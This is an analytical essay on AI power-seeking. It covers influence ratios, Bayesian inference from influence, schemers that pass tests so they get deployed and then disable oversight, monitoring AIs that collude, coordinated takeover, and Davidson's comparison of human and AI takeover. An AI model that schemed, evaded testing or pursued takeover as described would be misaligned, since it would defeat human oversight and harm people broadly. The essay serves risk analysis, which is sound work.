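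Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, makes this part of the definition of selection. He imagines a row of flasks containing solutions of different strengths, and someone who pours some of each into a separate beaker. If she pours more from the stronger flasks, the average strength will be higher in the beakers than in the flasks. If the amounts she pours are unrelated to strength, Price doesn't count it as selection, however much the amounts vary.

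Suppose one of 100 AI systems holds 60% of the influence and the other 99 divide the remaining 40% equally, so each of them holds about 0.404%. Exactly one of the 100 seeks power, and it is equally likely to be any of them. There is a 1% chance that it is the system with 60% of the influence and a 99% chance that it is one of the others. The expected influence share of power-seeking systems is therefore 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 0.404%, which is 1%, the same as the prevalence. It would also be 1% if all 100 systems had equal influence.

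The inequality does change the range of outcomes. With equal influence, the share is certain to be 1%. With unequal influence, it is almost always less than 1% but occasionally 60%. If harm were proportional to the share, the two cases would be equally bad on average. If serious harm required more than half the influence, the equal case would be safe and the unequal case would have a 1% chance of disaster. Concentrated influence is therefore a reason to worry about extreme outcomes even if it has no connection with goals, but it doesn't show that power-seeking systems will tend to have a disproportionate share.

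We can also calculate the most that inequality in influence could raise their share. The gap between the weighted and plain averages equals the correlation between influence and the trait, times the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the trait, times the standard deviation of influence divided by its average. A correlation can't be more than 1, so the gap can't be more than the product of the other two factors. For a yes-or-no trait with a prevalence of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.1. If the standard deviation of influence equals its average, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points, and the share is at most about 11%. The share reached 50% in the example of 1,000 systems because the standard deviation of influence was nearly five times its average and the correlation was exactly 1.

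Power-seeking goals can be correlated with influence even if systems don't gain influence by seeking power. Price gives the example of a prospector who picks out rocks with visible gold. If silver tends to occur in the same rocks, he will collect a lot of silver without looking for it. Similarly, companies might give the most influence to their most capable systems. If those systems were also more likely to have power-seeking goals, the influence ratio would be above 1 even if none of them had yet done anything to gain influence. If companies instead gave the most influence to the systems they had tested most thoroughly, and the tests were good, the ratio could be below 1.

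### What to measure influence by

This arithmetic requires a number for each system's influence. Influence can be measured in several ways, which can give very different ratios. Suppose one system in 100 seeks power. It uses 2% of the computing power, controls 0.1% of the money, and is the only one with permission to install software on the machines that run the others. Its influence ratio is about 2 by computing power and about 0.1 by money. If influence is measured by that permission, the system has all of it and the ratio is infinite.

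Computing power and money are the easiest to add up, but they measure the resources available to a system, which may do little with them. A system that uses thousands of chips to sort holiday photographs affects less than one that uses a single chip to approve loans. Permissions, meaning what a system may do without asking anyone, are closer to what worries people about AI. But they are hard to add up, because permission to read a calendar would count the same as permission to transfer a company's savings.

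Counterfactual effect, or how different the world would be without the system, seems closest to what we mean by influence. It is also the hardest to measure, and it doesn't divide neatly into shares. If either of two systems can stop a payment and both do so, removing one changes nothing, so each has no effect by this measure, even though together they stopped the payment. If the payment needs approval from both and both approve it, removing either would stop it, so the whole effect is attributed to each.

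Tarsney considers another measure, which takes the highest probability that the agent could give each event and averages these probabilities over all events. It doesn't predict what most agents would choose, but a measure of influence doesn't have to. A more serious problem for our purpose is that an agent with no influence doesn't score zero. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an event is any set of them, including the empty set, which never happens. An agent that can't affect anything scores 1/2, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite always add up to 1. An agent that can guarantee any outcome it likes scores 7/8, which is only 1.75 times as much. Influence ratios make sense only on a scale where zero means no influence, so we would have to subtract 1/2 from each score before dividing.

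Even when everyone agrees on what the resource is, having more of it may not mean having more influence. Suppose three AI systems with 50, 49 and 1 votes decide how to run a company, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. The groups that can pass a proposal are the systems with 50 and 49 votes, the systems with 50 and 1, and all three together. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how many of these groups each voter is critical to, meaning that the group would lose without that voter. The system with 50 votes is critical to all three groups, and each of the others is critical to one. That makes five critical positions, so the three systems have 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the voting power.

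If the system with one vote is the power-seeking one, it has 1% of the votes but 20% of the voting power, the same as the system with 49 votes. If one vote moved from the system with 49 votes to the largest system, the split would be 51, 48 and 1. The largest system could then pass any proposal alone, and the other two would have no voting power.

The 20% is also open to dispute. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is based on the order in which voters join a group, gives the smallest system 1/6 instead of 1/5. Neither index accounts for how the systems are likely to vote. If the two larger ones are copies of the same model and always agree, the smallest will never decide a vote.

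### When shares don't add up to one

Dividing influence into shares assumes that one system's gain is another's loss. This is true of a fixed stock of chips or money, but not of power in general. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each has complete power over the toppings because the others would defer. If there are four friends, dividing each one's power by the total gives each a share of 25%, as if each controlled only a quarter of the pizza. Adding a fifth, equally deferential friend would cut each share to 20% without reducing anyone's power.

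Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents have different goals and won't defer to one another, because one can then get its way only if the others can't stop it. Shares of influence are more meaningful in such conflicts, but they can be badly misleading when several systems can each act alone. If a company lets any one of four AI systems approve a payment, and one of the four is power-seeking, its share of the approval power is 25% by this arithmetic, but it can approve any fraudulent payment on its own.

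## What an AI system's influence tells us about its goals

If we learn that an AI system has become influential, for example that it now approves most of a large bank's loans, this may be evidence that the system is power-seeking. It depends on how the system gained its influence, and sometimes the news should make us think power-seeking is less likely.

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a system's influence should change the odds that it is power-seeking. We multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a power-seeking system would become influential divided by the chance that any other system would. If the prevalence is 2%, then 2,000 of every 100,000 systems are power-seeking and 98,000 are not, so the starting odds are 1 to 49.

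### Four ways of becoming influential

A company might give its AI systems influence without regard to their goals, for example by picking 1% of them at random. It would pick about 20 power-seeking systems and 980 others, so the chance that an influential system is power-seeking would still be 2%.

Or it might test every system and give influence to all those that pass. If the tests reject 90% of power-seeking systems and wrongly reject 10% of the others, 200 of the 2,000 power-seeking systems and 88,200 of the 98,000 others will pass. The likelihood ratio is the 10% pass rate for power-seeking systems divided by the 90% pass rate for the others, or 1/9, and the chance that an influential system is power-seeking falls from 2% to about 0.23%.

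A company that did no testing might let systems gain influence by their own efforts, such as attracting users and asking for wider permissions. Power-seeking systems would presumably try harder. If 20% of them succeed, compared with 0.5% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 40, and the chance that a system which gained influence is power-seeking rises to about 45%. If the company tests its systems first and then lets the ones that pass compete, we multiply the prior odds by both likelihood ratios, and the chance is about 8.3%.

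| How systems become influential | Power-seeking | Others | Chance that an influential system is power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of goals | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| By passing tests | 200 | 88,200 | 0.23% |
| By effort | 400 | 490 | 45% |
| By passing tests, then by effort | 40 | 441 | 8.3% |

These rates are invented, but they show how much can depend on a system's history. Good tests divided the odds by 9, but competition then multiplied them by 40, leaving the probability about four times higher than it was at the start. So a company can't show that its most influential systems are safe just by pointing out that they all passed the tests.

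If we don't know how a system became influential, we have to weight each percentage by the number of systems that become influential that way. Suppose one company with 100,000 systems relies on tests and another with 100,000 relies on competition. The first ends up with 88,400 influential systems, of which 0.23% are power-seeking, and the second with 890, of which 45% are. Of these 89,290 influential systems, 600 are power-seeking, which is 0.67%. An unweighted average of the two percentages would give about 23%.

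The likelihood ratio equals the influence ratio if all influential systems have the same amount of influence and the rest have none. In that case, the percentages in the table are also influence shares. If some influential systems have far more influence than others, the 45% that are power-seeking could hold nearly all the influence or very little of it.

### Tests that catch only the careless

The 8.3% figure assumes that the power-seeking systems that pass the tests are no better at winning influence than those that fail. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a reason to doubt this. It describes a test in which developers credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that cares only about reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. A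 schemer has a reason to refuse, because it wants the developers to deploy it. Schemers might still fail such tests if they can't tell a test from ordinary use or if the developers can inspect their reasoning, but according to the post, they should fail less often than other misaligned systems.

Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 power-seeking systems in the example are careless and 200 are careful. If 5% of the careless systems and 55% of the careful ones pass the tests, then 90 careless and 110 careful systems pass, for a total of 200, as before. Suppose also that careful systems succeed in winning influence 65% of the time, and careless ones 15% of the time. Without any tests, 400 of the 2,000 would win influence, also as before.

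But if the company tests first, about 85 power-seeking systems win influence instead of 40, and the chance that an influential system is power-seeking is 16% instead of 8.3%. The two pass rates and the two success rates are the same on average, but the chance nearly doubles because systems that are good at passing the test also tend to be good at winning influence. An auditor who multiplied the likelihood ratio from a study of testing by the ratio from a study of competition would miss this.

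### Influence, unintended influence and control

A system's operators may have wanted it to be influential, so it would be more worrying to learn that it had gained influence they did not intend. Gaining unintended influence is close to the definition of power-seeking, but a system can also gain it without trying. An administrator might give it too much access by mistake, or employees might come to rely on it so heavily that nobody checks its work. Suppose that over a year 10% of power-seeking systems gain some unintended influence and 0.05% of other systems do so by accident. That makes 200 power-seeking systems and 49 others, so a system with unintended influence has about an 80% chance of being power-seeking.

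Taking control of a country or the world is much harder to do by accident. If an AI system did this against its operators' wishes, we could be almost certain that it was power-seeking. An AI that took control because its operator ordered it to would not count as power-seeking, because it would have no more power than its operator intended. The takeover could still be bad for everyone else.

These three facts are easy to confuse because each could lead someone to call an AI powerful. Learning that a system is influential might change our estimate of the probability that it seeks power from 2% to 0.23% or to 45%. If we learn that it took control against its operators' wishes, we can be nearly certain that it seeks power, but we still don't know for what purpose.

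### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also mistakenly update on a fact that their starting estimate already reflects. Suppose an auditor studies only the 890 systems that became influential by effort and correctly reports that 45% of them are power-seeking. A colleague then multiplies the odds by 40 because these systems won their influence in open competition. The result, 97%, is far too high because the auditor's figure already reflected the competition. The same mistake can make systems look too safe. If an auditor studied only systems that had passed the tests and found that 0.23% were power-seeking, applying the tests' likelihood ratio again would give about 0.025%.

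It is easy to make this mistake with the six premises in Carlsmith's argument. His 65% probability that deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways already assumes that the systems are highly capable, so raising it because they would be very capable counts their capability twice. Similarly, the trillion dollars of damage is no reason to raise his 40% probability that humanity will be disempowered, because that figure already assumes the damage.

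Two facts that seem separate can also have the same cause. Suppose we learn that a system controls a lot of money, and then that it uses a lot of computing power. If it bought the computing power with the money, the second fact adds little evidence, so we shouldn't multiply by 40 again.

### Comparing those who would seize power

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to the most extreme case, asking whether it would be worse for a person to use AI to take over the world than for an AI to take it over. He published it through the research organisation Forethought as a rough note, with a warning about its methods and conclusions.

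He begins by comparing people and AI systems in general, and thinks today's models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life sometimes still does. Developers, by contrast, try to reward only good behaviour, and can watch a model in training much more closely than a society can watch its members.

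Davidson is less sure about future systems, because more of their training may consist of automated tasks, such as writing software, in which the reward goes to whatever gets the job done. This could instil drives such as making progress minute by minute or avoiding anything not strictly necessary for the task. An AI with such drives might use much of the future for things of no value to people. He still expects it to care somewhat about being helpful, harmless and honest, because some of its training would reward that.

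But he thinks we should compare the people who would seize power with the AIs that would, rather than the average person with the average AI. Both groups are probably worse than average. He thinks this changes our view of AIs more than our view of people, because we know roughly how much people's values vary but are very uncertain about the values of future AI systems. Those could be better than ours, or so alien that we would see no point in them. He draws two bell curves, one for people and one for AIs, showing how good their values might be. The AI curve has the better average but is wider. A line marks how bad somebody's values must be for them to seize power, and beyond it the AIs are worse on average.

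Davidson doesn't put numbers on his curves, so the ones here are made up to illustrate the argument. Suppose we score values, with higher scores being better. Scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for AIs. Anyone who scores below −1 seizes power. That threshold is one standard deviation below the mean for both groups, so about 16% of each would seize power. In a normal distribution, cases below that threshold are on average about 1.525 standard deviations below the mean. The humans who seize power therefore have an average score of about −1.53, and the AIs have an average of 1 − 2 × 1.525, or −2.05. We would expect an AI to score 1 point higher than a human, but if we learned that both would seize power, we would expect the AI to score about half a point lower.

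The result depends on the AI curve being much wider than the human one. If AIs also had a standard deviation of 1, only about 2% of them would seize power, and those that did would have an average score of about −1.37, slightly better than the average for humans who seize power.

The width of the human curve mostly shows how much people differ from one another, while the width of the AI curve shows how unsure we are about what AI values will be like. Among billions of people, some are almost certainly beyond the line, so the outcome depends on whether they get the chance to act on their values. AIs might all turn out to have similar values, in which case either nearly all of them would be beyond the line or hardly any would.

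### Weak restraint or bad values

Davidson draws this line but says it isn't quite the right way to think about the problem. Whether somebody seizes power depends more on whether they feel bound to cooperate with others and respect the law, property and freedom than on how good their long-term goals are. An agent that cares only about results has a reason to take over even if the results it wants are excellent.

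Davidson concludes that an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct and control it, but only a moderate reason to expect it to have bad values. That failure would probably suggest that their attempts to give it good values had also gone less well, but there may be special obstacles to making an AI corrigible that don't apply to giving it good values.

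This correction can reverse the result of the illustration. Suppose anyone whose restraint is more than one standard deviation below their group's average seizes power, and restraint is only partly correlated with good values. The average values score of those who seize power is then the group's mean minus 1.525 times the correlation times the standard deviation of values. If the correlation is 0.3 in both groups, the humans who seize power average about −0.46 and the AIs about +0.08. The AIs score worse only if the correlation is above about 0.66. A correlation of 1 gives the earlier figures of −1.53 for humans and −2.05 for AIs. Nobody knows the correlation for future AI systems, so the comparison depends heavily on a guess.

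The correlation might also be higher in people. Davidson thinks someone who would seize power for a small group is likely to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. He also thinks a human ruler is more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful. But he notes that people often behave badly as a means to something else, and a ruler with complete control and plenty of everything would have less reason to. If we leave the correlation for AIs at 0.3 and raise it to 0.6 for people, the average for people falls to about −0.92.

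He gives two further reasons for worrying less about AI takeover. He doubts that AI values would be truly alien, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AI systems both learn. He also thinks an AI able to seize power would have to be very intelligent, so it would avoid extremely damaging mistakes, such as mishandling threats. He acknowledges that a person who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

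Davidson thinks we should be more concerned about an AI's values if we suppose it has taken over, but he still leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. This conclusion is reasonable if AI values are much better than human values to begin with, and if having good values only weakly predicts that an AI will refrain from taking over. Neither assumption is secure, and Davidson's own worries about automated training are a reason to doubt the first.

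### What a takeover would say about the world

An earlier version of the argument, also titled *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, drew a long discussion when it was posted on the forum LessWrong. One commenter said the arguments had left him thinking, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would be better in expectation.

Evan Hubinger thought Davidson would be right if alignment turned out to be easy, but not if it was hard. He expected developers to rely increasingly on training that rewards results, and thought this would make alignment harder. Davidson agreed that the difficulty would affect the chance of a takeover, but asked whether it would also affect how bad a takeover would be. He was told it would affect both, because if alignment is hard, AI systems are more likely to have values that lead them to take over, and those values are likely to be worse.

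Discovering that one AI system is power-seeking can raise our estimate of how many others are. Suppose we think alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case 0.1% of systems are power-seeking, or hard, in which case 3.9% are. Our estimate of the prevalence is the average, 2%. If we then find that a randomly chosen system is power-seeking, the odds that alignment is hard become 39 to 1. Our estimate for the remaining systems therefore rises to about 3.8%, even though we haven't observed their behaviour directly.

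Another commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* said that a takeover would hardly change his view of the AI's goals. He already expected them to be bad, since a capable enough AI would behave well in training whatever its goals. If we were 95% sure that the AI's goals were bad, even a takeover with a likelihood ratio of 40 would only raise our confidence to 99.9%. His disagreement with Davidson is therefore mostly about the starting estimate, and conditioning more carefully on the takeover won't resolve it.

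Some of the other objections were about how bad the outcomes would be, rather than what a takeover reveals. One commenter argued that almost no competent people want human extinction, whereas many unintended AI goals would lead to it as a side effect. Another replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so we don't know what someone who could replace everyone with AI systems would do. Several commenters thought the world would be more likely to recover from a human ruler than from an AI, because the human might die or have a change of heart. Others pointed out that such a ruler could ask an AI how to live forever and stay in power. These arguments make the score in the illustration look too simple, since a human ruler with bad values might do less permanent harm than an AI with slightly better ones.

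The way power can be gained affects who ends up with it, among people as well as AI systems. One commenter observed that if AI companies protect their models poorly, the person who seizes power might be a thief who was able and willing to break into a large company or even the US government. If security is good, control is more likely to go to a better selection of people, but any AIs that take over will still be ones that were willing to scheme. This suggests that "the average person who would seize power", like "most AIs", has no fixed meaning, because the average depends on who gets an opportunity.

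Another comment concerned whether to work on alignment. This work makes the most difference in cases where people would only just fail or only just succeed, so those are the cases to compare. An AI that people had almost aligned would be more likely to have kept some human values than the average AI that takes over. Someone choosing what to work on may therefore need to condition on a near miss as well as a takeover.

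### What the power is for

Suppose each of the 2,000 power-seeking systems in the first example has one of three final goals. For 1,000 of them the goal is to calculate digits of pi, for 600 it is to make paperclips, and for 400 it is to make people happy by methods their operators have forbidden. If each system has a 20% chance of winning influence, we would expect 200, 120 and 80 of them to succeed, which keeps the proportions at 50%, 30% and 20%. Learning that a system won influence by effort therefore raises the chance that it is power-seeking from 2% to 45%, but doesn't change how likely a power-seeking system is to have each of these goals.

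Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, makes a similar argument about the very long run. He disputes the common view that competition will eventually weed out altruists and leave the world to the selfish. Suppose an altruist wants to fill the universe with happy people, and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist will gather resources too, or work with others to stop the rival, and spend his share on making people happy later, rather than start now and let the rival expand unchecked. In this argument, instrumental convergence applies to everyone who cares about the distant future.

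Christiano offers two reasons why history doesn't look like this. Animals, including humans, don't usually plan by working backwards from distant results, so evolution had to give them direct drives to reproduce and gather resources. Values also change a lot between generations, because children don't simply copy their parents' values and the founder of an organisation has to hire people with values of their own. Machines might be able to do that kind of planning and pass on their values exactly. If so, he thinks, natural selection would favour patience instead of selfishness. Patient investors make higher returns and end up with more of the wealth, and people who care what government looks like in 100 years will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win victories today.

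This supports the idea that influence is evidence of ambition and patience, but only weak evidence of what the power is for. Christiano wanted to show that the future would probably be good, so he also needed a claim about what patient people want. He expected humanity's long-term preferences to be only modestly worse than his own, by perhaps a factor of 10 and probably not a factor of 1,000. He admitted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals. We can't simply apply his claim about people's preferences to AI systems, because their long-term goals would come from their training.

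Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, doubts the claim even for people. Religious and political fanatics can also care intensely about the distant future, and Crawford thinks they may be more willing than others to seize power ruthlessly and silence their opponents. He also questions whether patience brings influence. People who care about the long term, and know how uncertain it is, have good reason to avoid drastic actions that might go badly wrong. Someone with short-term aims may have fewer qualms about reshaping an institution for personal advantage, with effects that may last for generations. If Crawford is right, influence may be better evidence of boldness and weak restraint than of patience.

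His objection also shows that influence is evidence about a system's final goals whenever those goals affect its chance of gaining influence. Suppose the systems that want to make people happy are reluctant to deceive anyone, and this cuts their chance of gaining influence from 20% to 5%. Only 20 of them would then gain influence, and they would make up about 6% of the influential power-seeking systems instead of 20%. But people might help these systems because they like the goal. If that raised their chance to 40% instead, 160 would gain influence, and they would make up a third.

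Some goals also require spending resources straight away. An AI that wants to relieve suffering today can't save everything for later, so it may lose ground to one that wants to make paperclips and is willing to wait a century to start. And an AI that wants to finish one small calculation may have little use for more power once it has a decent computer. An influential system is therefore less likely to have an urgent or easily satisfied goal, even if we can't infer from its influence which of the many ambitious, long-term goals it has.

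The blog post *On Evolved Values* is compatible with Christiano's view, though it seems at first to disagree. It argues that evolution selects creatures whose beliefs and values lead them to behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. It claims this only about the environments in which evolution selected them, and creatures with different values can behave the same way there. Somebody who wants descendants for their own sake might have as large a family as somebody who wants them as helpers in a thousand-year plan. We could tell them apart only if circumstances changed and descendants were no longer useful for the plan.

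The same difficulty arises within AI training. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, at least three kinds of system could do as well as possible in training. One wants reward, or something closely tied to it. Another is a schemer with almost any long-term goal, which seeks reward so that it will have influence after deployment. A third has a collection of narrower habits and aims that happen to earn high reward in the situations that came up. All three behave the same way in training, so their success doesn't tell us which one we have. The post warns against choosing whichever motive selection favours most, because, as in Bayes' rule, the starting probabilities matter too.

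A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why the difference matters later. A system that wants long-term power would behave identically before deployment to one with a collection of narrow habits. After deployment, when more is at stake, the power-seeking system might disable the company's oversight, while the other probably wouldn't come up with so unfamiliar a plan. Christiano and his rival may also be hard to tell apart at first, because both gather resources and reveal their goals only when they start to spend them. By then, anyone who dislikes those goals may be unable to do much about them.

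The follow-up post also says that the original model left out the effects of reflection, which might be the main source of AI motivations. Systems that can remember, communicate with one another and influence their own learning may change their goals after deployment. So even if we correctly inferred what a system wanted when it gained influence, it might want something different by the time it used that influence.

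## How the power within reach changes which systems seek it

A system's behaviour can also change while its goals stay the same. An AI that can do nothing useful with a stolen password has no reason to steal one, but it may have a good reason once it could use the password to take over a data centre. So even among a fixed group of systems with fixed goals, how common power-seeking is also depends on how much power is within their reach and how likely they are to get it.

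This differs from selection by competition, in which the systems that gain influence had different goals from the start. Here strong and weak systems may have the same goals, and the strong ones seek power more often because it is more likely to help them achieve those goals. A company can counter selection by finding the power-seeking systems early and denying them influence, but that won't work on a system that doesn't yet seek power and isn't hiding anything.

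Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made an early version of this argument in reply to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's list of goals that most AIs would share. Shulman argued that an AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, is less likely to win a conflict and has less reason to start one. Whether it does start one depends on how it rates cooperation compared with successful aggression and with failure.

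### What makes seeking power worthwhile

In 2025, Carlsmith returned to the subject in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thought his 2021 report had been too vague about instrumental convergence, because an AI can have some reason to seek power without having enough reason to do it. He now sets out three groups of conditions.

The agency prerequisites require the system to make plans, choose between them and act on its choice. A language model that writes a decent business plan might not meet this requirement, because it might not choose its words by predicting their effects. The system also has to stick to its plan, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. And it has to consider plans that involve seeking power. A sociopath might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, but Carlsmith would be uneasy relying on a superintelligent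 AI to keep overlooking plans it would like.

To be motivated to seek power, a system must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to get power and use it. Extra computing power might help with a coding task, but not if the task is due in ten minutes and stealing the computing power would take an hour.

The incentive prerequisites are that, all things considered, the system prefers its best plan for seeking power to its best alternative. Carlsmith breaks this comparison into four factors:

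- *Satisfaction* is how good the best alternative is by the system's own standards.
- *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but if she succeeds, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary, and her ambition depends on how much she wants $10 million in those circumstances. She may also be reluctant to lie and steal, and afraid of getting caught.

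Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on her preferences, but suppose she rates her present life at 60, life on the run with the money at 100, and failure at −50, and subtracts 20 for the lying and stealing. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 50 − 25 − 20 = 5 on average, which is less than 60, so she stays honest. If her chance were 95%, it would be worth 72.5 and she would steal. She would steal at any chance above about 87%, even though her preferences are the same in every case.

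Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet most of the agency and motivation prerequisites by default, because companies want systems that can run a project or help a business grow over several years. He is much less sure about the incentives. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is less sure about agency too. She imagines an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and plans strategy, but it doesn't look for strange new ways to make a profit, because it wasn't designed to pursue profit by every available means. Companies might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules.

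### A simple model

Tarsney says it would be most interesting to calculate how likely an AI is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would be costly. He leaves this to future research because it requires assumptions about the AI's goals. We can get a rough idea from very simple assumptions.

Suppose every system rates a successful attempt to gain power at 1 and a failed one at 0. Each rates its present situation at some number a, and these ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the chance of success is q, an attempt is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q on average, so a system seeks power when a is less than q. Because the ratings are evenly spread, the fraction of systems that seek power is also q. With a 1% chance of success, 1% of systems seek power, and with a 90% chance, 90% do.

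To include the other factors, let c be the cost of doing things the system is inhibited about, whether or not it succeeds, and let failure be worth −f. A system then seeks power if

q − (1 − q)f − c > a

The table gives the fraction that do.

| Chance of success | No inhibition, failure worth 0 | Inhibition of 0.3 | Failure worth −1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
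| 90% | 90% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

When the chance of success is 50%, fear of failure deters every system from seeking power. At 99%, it deters hardly any, but inhibition still lowers the fraction of systems that seek power by 30 percentage points.

In the model, power-seeking systems can also hold far more than their share of influence without any selection for their goals. Suppose there are 1,000 weak systems with one unit of influence each and a 1% chance of success, and 10 strong systems with 100 units each and a 90% chance. Both groups have the same spread of goals. With no inhibition and failure worth 0, 10 weak systems and 9 strong ones seek power. Prevalence is only 1.9%, but those 19 systems hold 910 of the 2,000 units, or about 46%. The influence ratio is about 44, so an observer might wrongly conclude that worse goals had helped some systems become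 strong.

### Which assumptions matter

The fraction of systems that seek power equals the chance of success only because satisfaction is assumed to be evenly spread. Tarsney mentions that calculation would also be possible if a system's utility for each outcome were an independent random number from 0 to 1. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, all equally likely if the system does nothing. Nearly every system would then rate its present situation close to 0.5, because good and bad outcomes average out. If success brings a system its favourite outcome and failure its least favourite, almost no systems would seek power at a 40% chance of success, and almost all would at 60%. With evenly spread satisfaction, the fraction would only rise from 40% to 60%.

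The model also assumes that every system would prefer certain success to its present situation, which is a strong form of instrumental convergence. If 40% of systems wouldn't seek the power even when success was certain, and the rest were as before, only 54% of all systems would seek it at a 90% chance of success, and the fraction could never exceed 60%.

It also treats the choice as now or never. A system with a 1% chance of succeeding today may prefer to wait if it expects a 50% chance next year, or it may act now if it expects its developers to replace it before then.

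### When success is nearly certain

Much of the classic writing on AI risk concerns an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for the AI to achieve "complete world domination". Carlsmith discusses a slightly stronger condition, in which the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways.

If takeover is easy, the AI has little reason to worry about failing. If there are many ways to take over, the AI can probably find one that avoids its inhibitions. For example, an AI that won't lie might find a plan that doesn't involve anything it considers lying. In the last row of the table, the figure for an AI population with both restraints would rise from 68% to 98% if every system found such a plan. Carlsmith notes that ease and variety are separate conditions, though he expects them to often go together.

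Only satisfaction and ambition then remain, and very little ambition may be enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom imagines an AI that is given the task of making a single paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure it has succeeded. However, Carlsmith thinks people might be able to block most routes to takeover if they could control an AI's inhibitions well. They could make it averse to lying, hacking, manipulation, takeover itself, and anything its operators would object to at the time.

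Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from his theorems. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, no situation is better than having absolute power and most are worse, so the agent may make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. Absolute power is probably impossible, but such an agent would find near-absolute power almost as attractive. Tarsney allows exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power requires very large sacrifices.

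He contrasts this with a world like ours, in which even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power is usually risky in such a world, and it rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. He thinks instrumental convergence may therefore be of little use there for predicting what AI agents will do. The simple model supports this view. When success is nearly certain, the two ways of spreading satisfaction give almost the same answer, but at a 40% chance of success, one gives 40% and the other almost nothing.

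### Global vulnerability

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities improved extremely fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist, some of them would be improving security and watching for trouble, and other companies' systems would be advancing too.

He thinks it will be much harder to avoid what he calls a global vulnerability condition. In this condition, people stay in control only because they restrict what AIs can do, because AIs with a real chance of gaining power choose not to try, or through a mixture of the two. Restricting a superintelligent AI will probably take a lot of work by other AIs that are almost as capable, and those AIs might join forces with it or seek power separately. A monitoring AI with few opportunities to gain power itself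 could still do great harm by approving another system's dangerous plan.

The appendix to his essay distinguishes several forms of vulnerability. A company might rely on its security to contain its AI, or it might know that the AI could break out and rely on the AI not wanting to. The danger might be local, if the AI could only interfere with its own training, or global, if it could help to disempower humanity. It might come from one system or require several, which could cooperate or act independently. In the worst cases, any system or group of systems that wanted a global takeover could easily achieve one.

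None of this means that AIs would seek power. Carlsmith compares the situation to doing an experiment beside a supervolcano. The experimenters need the volcano not to erupt, but perhaps it was never going to. Similarly, an ordinary training process might produce AIs that aren't interested in a 1% chance of taking over the world if pursuing it would require a lot of lying, stealing and murder.

But the chance of success could rise for many systems at once, for example during a war or a natural disaster. One system's attempt might also encourage others. Suppose a system acting alone has a 10% chance of success, and each 10% of systems that join raises everyone's chance by 8 points. In the simple model, 10% of systems would act at first, raising the chance to 18%. Then 18% would act, raising it again, and the process would level off when half of the systems had joined. This ignores that they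 would have to share whatever they won. Carlsmith points out that deals to share power make success less valuable to each system, and that anyone predicting such a deal should explain why the AIs didn't make one with people instead.

### Whether takeover would be worth it

Grace doubts that many realistic goals would justify taking over the universe. She gives the example of her own desire for romance. Ruling the universe might help with that, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that she doesn't consider it, and she thinks the same is true of almost any human goal. Takeover is probably easier for AIs, but she questions whether it is so much easier that a plan that would be laughable for a human becomes an AI's best option. She imagines superintelligent systems working to increase Amazon's market share, broadly within the law. In this scenario, people buy an incredible amount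 from Amazon, perhaps too much, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy.

She also points out that short-term goals give little reason for conquest. A player who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to get better at chess. People often have goals that span years but seldom a century, so companies may have little reason to train AIs with very long-term goals.

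Grace's objection is a good one against anyone who infers "the AI will take over" directly from "power would be useful". In the model's terms, she thinks the chance of success is tiny compared with how good the alternatives are. But she agrees that an effortless takeover would be useful, so her objection weakens as takeover gets easier, and she says herself that how hard it would be is an empirical question.

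An AI's alternatives to seeking power might also improve as it becomes more capable. Suppose a system's rating of its present situation rises from 0.2 to 0.95 while its chance of success rises from 1% to 90%. It will not seek power at either stage. Its alternatives would be more likely to improve if AIs could use what they earned for their own purposes, but Grace expects the money to go mostly to their owners.

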